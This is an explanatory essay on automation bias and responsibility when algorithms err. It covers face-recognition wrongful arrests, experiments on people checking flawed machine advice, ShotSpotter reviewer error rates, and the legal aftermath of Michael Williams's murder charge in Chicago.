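The formula for weighing evidence from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance the suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a fingerprint, she might pick an innocent man 5% of the time, so her choice would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 92%. If the innocent man is a close lookalike found among millions of photos, she might pick him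 40% of the time, and her choice would raise the probability to only 60%. A detective who treated the two identifications as equally strong would be making a serious mistake.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how weak such a confirmation can be. Kashmir Hill (2020) reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* that police investigating the theft of watches from a Shinola shop sent a still from its surveillance video to the Michigan State Police. The face-recognition search returned Williams's old driving-licence photo, which his lawyers at the ACLU later said had ranked only ninth among the candidates. The state police warned in the document they sent back that the match was "not a positive identification" and did not give grounds for an arrest.

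Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who worked with the shop. She picked Williams, but she had not been there during the theft and was only comparing the photo with the same surveillance video that the software had used. After an examiner, a detective and the contractor had all endorsed the match, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and young daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He recalled a detective saying that "the computer" must have got it wrong.

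An eyewitness can make the same mistake. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. Face recognition had produced her 2015 mugshot, and the victim then picked her from a lineup. Unlike the contractor, he had a memory of the woman police were looking for, because he had spent time with her. But nobody had described that woman as visibly pregnant. Police held Woodruff for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case the following month.

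The New York Times reported a similar case in August 2025. New York police had arrested Trevis Williams after software suggested him as a possible match for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. The woman picked Williams from a photo lineup, though she had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. His phone records suggested he was miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

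### Rules that a lineup can satisfy

Many police departments treat a face recognition match as a lead that officers must corroborate with other evidence before arresting anyone. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), found that 15 of the 23 departments for which it had detailed enough records, spread across 12 states, had arrested people identified by face recognition without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

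The 23 departments were not a random sample, because most departments either keep no such records or would not release them. So 15 out of 23 is not a national rate, but the investigation does show that departments often don't follow the rule. Those that keep poor records may not follow it any better.

The same reporters counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against all eight. The count dates from January 2025, before Trevis Williams's arrest, and other cases have probably gone unnoticed. No public body keeps a complete list, and defendants often never learn that a face-recognition match led police to them. An innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may not appear in any count. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases without knowing how many searches police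 run and how many lead to arrests.

A ban on arrests based on a match "alone" also lets police make an arrest after a match and a photo lineup. Robert Williams, Woodruff and Trevis Williams had all been picked from a lineup, so police could say they had more than a match. When Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer arrest someone solely because of a match, or because of a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They now need independent evidence connecting the person to the crime. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

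Police usually have more time to find such evidence after a face recognition match than after a gun alert. Officers who think a student is armed have minutes to decide what to do, and those who respond to a gunshot alert may worry that the shooter is still nearby. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams about ten months after the search that produced his photo, and in that time they could have asked where he was during the theft. He later found a video he had posted from his car around the time of the theft, on his way home from work.

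## Why do people asked to check a machine pass on its errors?

People who check a machine pass on many of its errors because it is usually right, checking takes effort, and people often misjudge the same cases the machine gets wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine missed it. A gunshot reviewer makes the first kind of error by approving a firecracker because the software flagged it, and the second by letting a real shot go because the software labelled it a helicopter.

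### The cockpit experiments

The early research was about pilots. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a flight simulation experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students kept a plane on target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight short flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

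Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake.

Students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because they did much better when the aid was right. An aid can therefore raise average accuracy while making people worse at handling the cases it gets wrong.

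The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So knowing that a machine makes mistakes may not be enough for people to catch a particular one. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission.

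The result for pairs suggests that adding a person may not make a system safe. But the co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, and nobody asked them to make a separate judgment before they saw the aid's instruction.

In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They also found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention.

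### When people stop believing alarms

Frequent false alarms can cause the opposite problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how researchers distinguish misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, which means neglecting it, often because of false alarms. In hospitals, where monitors beep all day, people call this kind of disuse alarm fatigue.

Gunshot alerts could easily have this effect. New York police confirmed 13% of alerts in June 2023, so officers went to nearly eight alerts for each one that produced evidence of gunfire. Some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably real, but officers found nothing when they searched. Chicago's police department gave alerts high priority, so officers could not ignore them, but they could search less carefully. If they did, they would have found fewer casings, and the system would have looked less accurate than it was.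 Nobody has measured whether this happened.

In the Chicago figures that Max reported, reviewers rejected about 15 sounds for every one they approved, so they too could come to expect the next sound to be harmless. That expectation would lead them to miss shootings, whereas following the software's gunfire labels would lead to false alerts.

Surveys give only weak evidence about such effects. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that specialists in brain imaging were more likely than other radiologists to say the time they spent on the tool's false positives outweighed its benefits. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the survey did not measure whether anyone had started to ignore the tool.

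### Doctors given wrong advice

Many of the recent experiments involve doctors. Researchers can use biopsies or later scans to establish the right diagnosis, though they can rarely tell for certain whether a bang in the street was a gunshot.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the clearest experiment is one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

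Training people to use AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad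 advice was probably larger.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar effect among trainee radiologists. They chose the right next step for the patient 84% of the time when the AI's risk estimate was accurate and 67% of the time when it was wrong. Trainees early in their residency did much worse with wrong estimates, while the performance of advanced trainees barely changed.

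All three experiments compared wrong advice with right advice. These comparisons don't show how the doctors would have done without advice, so the differences combine the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Still, even inexperienced radiologists seem unlikely to get four out of five mammograms wrong on their own. The machine was also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Rarer errors could do less damage overall but be harder to catch, because people would not expect them.

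Evidence from ordinary medical practice is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. The doctors were evidently not copying the assessments wholesale, but the comparison did not test how they would respond to an incorrect assessment.

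### When people catch the errors

People sometimes correct the machine, and they are often right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. In 52 of those 76, they found a fracture that the AI missed. These figures cover only disagreements, so they do not show how often the radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes.

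*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully what a second person adds. Either a radiologist or an AI system marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. Four other radiologists then reviewed the marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The researchers knew which women had cancer.

| First reader's result | Number | What the second reader did |
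|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | Corrected 193, accepted 201 |
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found 20, missed 32 |
| Correctly found cancer | 316 | Accepted 303, dismissed 13 |
| Correctly cleared | 998 | Accepted 943, raised 55 new false alarms |

The second readers reduced false alarms from 394 to 256 and missed cancers from 52 to 45, but they still accepted just over half of the false alarms they reviewed. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found, so a human check can introduce errors as well as remove them.

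The odds that the reviewers would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a colleague, so they were not especially deferential to the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine. If police behave similarly, they may be less likely to question an alert when they think a human expert identified the gunshot.

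How often the second readers corrected the AI also depended on the kind of mistake. They corrected it 63% of the time when it flagged large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of the time when it flagged harmless masses. They presumably looked at both with the same care, but masses are harder to tell from cancer.

Effort and attitudes towards AI also seem to affect whether people correct a machine's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

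People may also be more careful with their own work than with an experimenter's. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. It was more common among online workers, who had little reason to check each answer and earned more by working quickly.

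### Judges who overrule a score

Judges in many US courts receive a computer-generated score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) finds that these scores have changed decisions only modestly, which suggests that people do not always defer to machines. In the first randomised trial in real courtrooms, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who did not see one.

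In Virginia, judges relied on the scores less over time. They were also lenient with young defendants who had high scores, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They may have thought that young people deserved a second chance, whatever the risk.

Overruling a machine helps only if the person has a good reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked, such as the violent details of a charge. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict risk. A gunshot reviewer has little relevant information that the machine lacks.

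### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better in each experiment, people alone or AI alone.

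The outcome depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

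The gap remains with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies did not test the AI alone. The exact numbers may also change, because AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction and the three researchers checked only small samples of that work.

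People and AI did better together when they divided the work. In the 2024 analysis, the AI's explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Trusting the Tool* mentions one possible reason for the mixed results: explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check but can increase it otherwise.

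ShotSpotter could resemble either the hotel reviews or the birds, since nobody has published separate accuracy figures for its software and its reviewers.

### What an independent check is worth

A reviewer's value depends heavily on whether they form their own judgment. Suppose the software wrongly flags 2% of sounds that are not gunfire, and a reviewer who listens without knowing how the software classified them passes one in five of these errors. Together, they would wrongly flag 0.4% of such sounds (2% × 0.2).

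Now suppose the same reviewer sees the software's verdict first, follows it 80% of the time, and otherwise judges as before. The reviewer passes 80% of the errors by following the software, and another 4% (0.2 × 0.2) by making the same mistake independently. The combined error rate is therefore 1.68% (2% × 0.84). The reviewer is just as good at recognising gunshots but removes only 16% of the software's errors instead of 80%.

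With *m* for the software's error rate, *c* for the share of decisions in which the reviewer follows the software, and *r* for the share of its errors that the reviewer would pass independently, the formula is:

combined error rate = *m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*)

The effect on alerts is easier to see with the earlier example of 1,000 loud noises, of which 20 are gunshots. Suppose the software flags 19 of the gunshots and 2% of the other 980 noises, and that the reviewer, judging independently, would recognise 90% of the flagged gunshots:

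| | Real gunshots passed | False alerts | Precision | Flagged sounds approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 19 | 19.6 | 49% | All |
| Independent reviewer | 17.1 | 3.9 | 81% | 54% |
| Reviewer who follows the software 80% of the time | 18.6 | 16.5 | 53% | 91% |

SoundThinking has said that its reviewers agree with the software more than 90% of the time. That rate alone cannot show whether they are deferring to the software, because the deferential reviewer in this example would agree that often, and so would an independent reviewer checking much more accurate software.

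The assumption that an independent reviewer passes only one error in five may be optimistic. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately and a second person breaks any tie. They used more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

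But the procedure was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who saw the AI's wrong advice after reaching a different answer kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tie-breakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they could not have been deferring to it. They tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, probably because the cases were hard.

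Tie-breakers accepted 53% of the AI's wrong answers, and the second readers in the mammogram study accepted 51% of false alarms. If a gunshot reviewer passed half of the software's errors even without seeing its verdict, the error rate would fall from 2% to 1% instead of to 0.4%. Both the software and a person may mistake a firecracker echoing between buildings for a gunshot. Such shared mistakes could be especially common with ShotSpotter, because its software was trained on earlier reviewers' labels.

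The procedure Berger and colleagues tested did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and people often ignored it. Only 34% of people who disagreed with correct advice changed their answer, while tie-breakers reached the correct answer in 71% of such cases.

These people seem much less deferential than the doctors and students in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already reached an answer when they considered the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public made an identification before an AI system advised them. One group switched to a wrong answer at a rate of only 9.0%, and the other at 3.9%. Deciding first protects people from bad advice, but it can make them too reluctant to accept good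 advice.

### What carries over to gunshot alerts

Nobody has run such an experiment with gunshot reviewers. The closest comparison is with the radiologists who checked a first reader's marks, because they were also trained and doing their usual kind of work. The comparison suggests gunshot reviewers catch a good share of the software's errors and let many others through. But they have less than a minute per sound and probably see the software's label before they decide.

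Gunshot reviewers also get little feedback on their decisions. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy that a suspicious mass was harmless. But a reviewer who approves the sound of a nail gun as gunfire will usually hear nothing more about it, and may approve the same sound more confidently the next time. Experience may make reviewers faster and more consistent without making them more accurate.

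Reviewers rejected most of the sounds they reviewed in Chicago, so they may not defer much to the software. But it is unclear how many of those sounds the software had labelled gunfire.

Reviewers may also choose to pass on doubtful sounds. In the example above, the independent reviewer prevents about 16 false alerts but dismisses about two real gunshots. If missing a shooting is nine times as bad as a false alert, those two dismissals do slightly more harm than the 16 false alerts would, and the city would be better off with the software alone. But a reviewer who recognised 95% of the gunshots would dismiss only one and be well worth having. A city cannot tell whether its reviewers are biased or sensibly cautious unless it knows how often they make each kind of mistake.

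Patrol officers can look for evidence that the software never had, but they can rarely prove an alert wrong. The students in the flight simulator could check a gauge that was always right, while an officer learns much less from finding an empty street. School safety staff in Baltimore County cancelled the Kenwood alert within two minutes because they had the picture. Without anything comparable, an officer may still believe there was a shooting even after a careful search.

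Judges have more time than reviewers or officers, and the studies of risk scores suggest that they are quite willing to overrule a machine. But those scores concern a decision that judges make every day and have their own views about. Judges don't have that experience with telling gunshots from firecrackers in recordings from rooftop microphones, and they depend on lawyers to present evidence about how often the system is wrong. When a defence lawyer concedes that the alert was accurate, as Avan Nimmer's did in Wisconsin, even a judge with no automation bias may pass on any error.

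## Who is held responsible when an alert is wrong?

Often, nobody is held responsible. In the best-documented case, Michael Williams spent nearly eleven months in custody in Chicago on a murder charge that relied on a ShotSpotter alert. The alert may have been right that someone fired a gun, but prosecutors dropped the charge for lack of evidence. The city paid Williams $500,000 without accepting fault, and SoundThinking took credit for his release.

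### From a bang to a murder charge

Late on 31 May 2020, during the unrest after the police murder of George Floyd, Williams gave 25-year-old Safarian Herring a lift. The fullest account of what followed comes from Williams's side, in the MacArthur Justice Center's *Amended Civil Rights Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022). It alleges that they were driving north on South Stony Island Avenue when a bullet came through the open front window and hit Herring. Williams drove him to a hospital and gave his own name to a security guard. Herring died about two days later.

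At 11:46 p.m., ShotSpotter's sensors had picked up a single bang near where the avenue meets East 63rd Street. According to the Associated Press, the software labelled it a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to a gunshot. The company says this took less than a minute.

On 4 June, a police officer gave detectives an Investigative Lead Summary, the kind of preliminary report that prosecutors used against Angelo Weeden in Pittsburgh. Its map had a pin in the northbound lane, inside a circle showing an 82-foot margin of error. According to the summary, the location was approximate, an enclosed space might affect detection, and police should corroborate the data with evidence such as casings and witness statements. A detective nevertheless wrote that ShotSpotter had "pinpointed the gunshot's exact location".

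None of the surveillance video police collected showed the shooting. According to the complaint, one camera recorded a dark car in the lane beside Williams's at about the time of the bang. The dark car crept into the crosswalk, then sped left through a red light. Moments later, Williams's car accelerated straight across the intersection.

Detectives concluded that Williams had shot Herring inside the car. According to the complaint, they had no gun, eyewitness or motive. The medical examiner found no evidence of a close-range shot, which was hard to reconcile with a shot from the next seat. A state laboratory also found no gunshot residue on the passenger headrest, though that proves little.

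Police arrested Williams on 28 August 2020. Two days later, a judge found probable cause to hold him, after a detective stated that "the gunshot had come from within the vehicle". A grand jury indicted him for first-degree murder on 22 September. The company did not produce its forensic report until 8 February 2021, although under Chicago police policy, investigators were supposed to obtain one for use in prosecutions.

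### What the alert could show

Someone shot Herring on that avenue at about that time, so the reviewer may well have been right to overrule the software. The detectives were wrong to treat a pin on a map as evidence of whether the gun was inside or outside the car, because a circle that covered much of the junction would also have covered a car in the next lane.

If anything, the alert was evidence in Williams's favor. According to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*, Chicago's contract warned that the system could not usually be relied on to detect shots inside vehicles or buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors detect 80% of shots fired outdoors and 20% of those fired inside a car. If the two locations seemed equally likely beforehand, a detection would make it 80% likely that the shot was fired outdoors.

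Williams's open window might narrow that difference by letting more sound out. If the bang was a firecracker after all, it showed nothing about where the gun was. In either case, the alert was not evidence that Williams had fired the gun.

More attention went to Vice's accusation, in July 2021, that ShotSpotter had changed the alert's coordinates to a place near Williams's car. The company sued for defamation, and its *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022) includes a clarification that the Associated Press had made to a similar story of its own. The street address changed between ShotSpotter's two reports, but the maps and GPS coordinates in both showed the same junction. The company explained that those coordinates fell inside a large park whose official address was about a mile away.

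Moving the coordinates would have meant altering the evidence to fit the police theory, but the company had only corrected the address label. That difference changes the gist of Vice's reporting, although Vice's lawyer replied that it did not. The complaint's argument that the wrong address should have warned detectives that the pin was imprecise is also weak, because the margin of error printed around the pin was a much better warning.

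### What each party said about its own part

Williams's public defenders filed a 41-page motion on 22 April 2021, asking for a hearing on whether ShotSpotter evidence was reliable. On 11 June, prosecutors withdrew the evidence instead of defending it. On 23 July, they asked the judge to dismiss the case, and Williams went home that evening. He said he had caught COVID-19 in jail, come close to suicide and developed a tremor in his hand.

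He sued the city and the officers a year later. The parties' explanations come from the court record and public statements, including one SoundThinking (2026) issued after the city agreed to pay.

| Party | Its part in the case | What it said about that part |
|---|---|---|
| SoundThinking | Labelled the sound a gunshot and supplied both reports | It "identifies gunfire, not individuals"; police and prosecutors alone decide on arrests and charges |
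| Police officers | Investigated and arrested Williams | Prosecutors obtained the indictment, and a judge and a grand jury had found probable cause |
| Prosecutors | Took the case to a grand jury, then dropped it | After a "thorough reevaluation", they had too little evidence to continue |
| City of Chicago | Bought the system, set police policy and paid Williams | The judgment does not find that his claims were valid or that the city was responsible |
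| Williams | Drove Herring to hospital | Someone fired into the car, and officers accused him out of "blind faith" in ShotSpotter |

None of these explanations is plainly false, but together they place no one at fault. They also don't explain why the reviewer heard a gunshot when the software had classified the sound as a firecracker.

SoundThinking's account is the most detailed but also the most selective. The company stresses that the arrest report never mentioned ShotSpotter, which matches the complaint's description of the report. But a prosecutor confirmed in court that the grand jury had heard ShotSpotter evidence, and according to the complaint, a detective told Williams during questioning that the system "can pinpoint exactly where that occurs".

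The company believes it was responsible for Williams's release. It says that once it learned of the prosecutors' theory that the shot was fired inside a car, it told them that ShotSpotter was not designed to detect gunfire in an enclosed vehicle and that the acoustic evidence did not support their case. It adds that Williams's lawyers had the same evidence but "failed to raise the issue".

Those lawyers had challenged the whole system seven weeks before prosecutors withdrew the evidence. They may not have raised the specific point about enclosed vehicles, but they had forced prosecutors either to defend ShotSpotter in court or do without it. The lawyers' challenge and SoundThinking's warning probably both contributed to the withdrawal, though the company's statement gives no date for the warning and so doesn't show which came first.

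The company also points out that Herring's family has not had justice. According to the complaint, his mother had information that someone might have set him up, and he had survived another shooting two weeks earlier, but detectives did not seriously pursue either lead. If so, their confidence in the in-car theory also hurt the investigation of his death.

### How the law divides responsibility

Williams did not sue SoundThinking. The filing placed the blame "squarely on investigating officers", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit*. But US law makes it hard to hold officers liable for an honest mistake. Judge Lindsay Jenkins explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) that probable cause is an "absolute defense" to a false arrest claim. Probable cause depends on what officers knew at the time, so an officer who reasonably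 relies on a wrong alert, along with other evidence, may lawfully arrest an innocent person.

Approval by others can further protect the officer. An indictment usually breaks the legal chain of causation between the arresting officer and the prosecution. The main exception is for officers who improperly influenced the decision to indict, for example by misleading prosecutors or hiding evidence that helped the suspect.

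This rule makes sense if prosecutors and grand jurors examine the evidence themselves, but less so if they repeat what the officer told them, because the same untested claim then gains legal protection each time someone accepts it. Jenkins recognised part of this problem when she let Williams pursue his claim over his detention, because he alleged that the judge and grand jury had relied on false police statements. But she dismissed his state-law claim for malicious prosecution, with permission to refile, because the complaint did not allege that officers had misled the prosecutors.

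Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The court in Jenkins left that question for later, since it usually depends on facts that a court does not yet have when a case begins. The defence could be strong in disputes over alerts, because courts have not settled how far police may rely on them.

Prosecutors have even more protection. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the US Supreme Court gave them absolute immunity from damages for starting a prosecution and presenting the case, even if they act in bad faith. This is meant to let them make decisions without fearing a lawsuit from every defendant. Because of this immunity, Williams could not recover damages from the prosecutors who had presented the ShotSpotter evidence to the grand jury.

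A city has no such immunity, but it is not automatically liable for its officers' actions. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Williams's complaint offers some support for this argument by quoting a Chicago police order that sent officers to "the precise location" given by ShotSpotter. That wording may have encouraged detectives to treat the mapped location as more exact than it was.

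However, the first judge in the case paused the gathering of evidence about the city's policies in January 2023, while lawyers investigated the individual officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. This is a sensible way to save work, because a city is usually not liable unless an officer violated someone's rights. But it means that a court may not examine a city's decision to use a system until long after it has examined the people who used it.

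Williams's claims became a separate case in February 2024. According to Justia's *Williams v. City of Chicago et al* (2024), a magistrate judge soon ordered the city to hand over documents discussing the alerts' limitations, including that they do not show a shot's exact location. The case ended before a jury could decide whether the city had known the limits of this evidence, which its detectives had called exact.

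### Who pays

SoundThinking paid Williams nothing because it was not a party to the case. Anyone who sued the company over a mistaken alert would have a difficult case. In Rochester, a federal judge dismissed Silvon Simmons's claims against it because his evidence could show at most a mistake. The company can also point to the warnings in its contract and on its reports, and to the later decisions of police and prosecutors.

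According to the complaint, the Chicago contract, like New York's performance score, did not penalise false alerts. SoundThinking met its target if police reported no more than one missed or misplaced shooting for every ten alerts. In just under six months of 2021, police reported 466. There were more than 20,000 alerts in that period, so they could have reported about 2,000 before the company missed its target. SoundThinking disputes that its contracts ignore false alerts, but Chicago police reported no false alerts in those months anyway.

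When officers lose or settle a civil rights case, their employer almost always pays. Illinois law requires local governments to cover compensatory damages for what employees do in the course of their jobs, though not punitive damages. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz studied payments by dozens of US police departments and found that governments had paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered. This ensures that victims get paid, since few officers could afford a large judgment, but it also means that the officers and the company bear little of the cost.

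Chicago resolved Williams's case in March 2026 through an offer of judgment. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a defendant can offer to let the court enter judgment against it for a fixed sum. If the plaintiff refuses and then wins no more than that at trial, he must pay the defendant's costs from after the offer. In a civil rights case, he also cannot recover his own lawyers' fees for that period. A plaintiff with a good but uncertain case therefore has a strong reason to accept.

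Williams accepted a $500,000 judgment, or about $1,500 for each day in custody. While he was in jail, the city extended its ShotSpotter contract for more than $9 million a year, so the judgment cost about as much as 20 days of the service.

WTTW News reports that the city council must approve any settlement above $100,000 but did not have to approve this payment, because it was a judgment. Council members therefore never had to debate in public what had gone wrong and vote on the payment, though they had argued at length about whether to keep ShotSpotter. Jonathan Manes, one of Williams's lawyers, said he was glad to get him "some measure of justice".

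In August 2025, the city had agreed to pay $90,000, also below the council's threshold, to two men who said officers had stopped them improperly because of alerts. WTTW News does not name the men, but they are almost certainly Daniel Ortiz and Derick Scruggs, who had originally sued alongside Williams.

Ortiz was doing his family's laundry on an April afternoon in 2021 when an alert reported a single gunshot nearby. By his account, officers handcuffed and searched him, though workers at the laundromat and the shop next door had heard no shots. One officer watched the shop's security video and said nobody in it was acting as if there had been a gunshot. Police then arrested Ortiz over marijuana and prescription pills they found in his car, and a court dismissed the charges the next day.

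Scruggs, an armed security guard, said officers detained him 12 minutes after the sound, outside the shop where he worked. They let him go, then came back the next day and arrested him because his guard registration had lapsed. Prosecutors dropped that charge two months later.

These two cases are more typical than Williams's, since police find no gun and no evidence of a shooting after most alerts that lead to stops. Such cases are also the least likely to reach a court, because few people would sue over a night in jail, and even fewer over a pat-down, particularly if they never learned that an alert had brought the officers there.

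### Scapegoats and paper safeguards

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

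One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation normally handled. They made serious mistakes. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to how the system had made those errors more likely.

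Williams did not sue the ShotSpotter reviewer, and nobody has shown that the reviewer was wrong. But the reviewer looks like an obvious person to blame for a wrong alert, with under a minute to decide and no view of the street. The complaint describes the reviewer as a "low-level" operator, and Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, has called the system "overly susceptible to human error".

The detectives got more of the blame, but they don't fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone well. They had nearly three months, search warrants and an autopsy report, which gave them far more control than a pilot has in a falling plane. They also suffered few of the consequences, since the city paid. The principal who missed the cancellation message at Kenwood High School is a better example.

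In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. These criticisms apply even when no individual is wrongly blamed for an error.

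Much of the Williams case fits this. SoundThinking told police in its summary to corroborate the contents, and police policy called for a forensic report. A judge and a grand jury also had to approve the case. These safeguards all relied on people, and they failed for months because detectives allegedly ignored the first two and supplied the evidence to the judge and grand jury. The safeguards still gave both the company and the police a defence afterwards, since SoundThinking could say that the decisions belonged to police and prosecutors, and the officers could cite the judge and grand jury.

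Green's account fits the start of the case less well. He is concerned with people who fail to correct an algorithm, but here a reviewer overruled one. If the reviewer had accepted the software's label, police would have received no alert and might never have suspected Williams. Later, the detectives credited ShotSpotter with their own conclusion that the shot came from inside the car, which the system had never indicated. This also differs from Green's account, because the machine's reputation made a human guess look more reliable.

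It is also hard to show that human review persuaded cities to accept ShotSpotter. The company sold the system for years before it hired reviewers in 2011. Dispatchers and police checked the sounds themselves in that period, so a person was always involved, but customers were willing to buy the system without expert reviewers.

Still, when nobody is blamed, Green's argument explains more than Elish's, because it predicts that responsibility will get lost among people who were each supposed to check something. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials, and it can happen without a computer. He argued that each official should still answer for what they personally did and could have known, instead of sharing a vague collective guilt.

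### Should a detector answer for an arrest?

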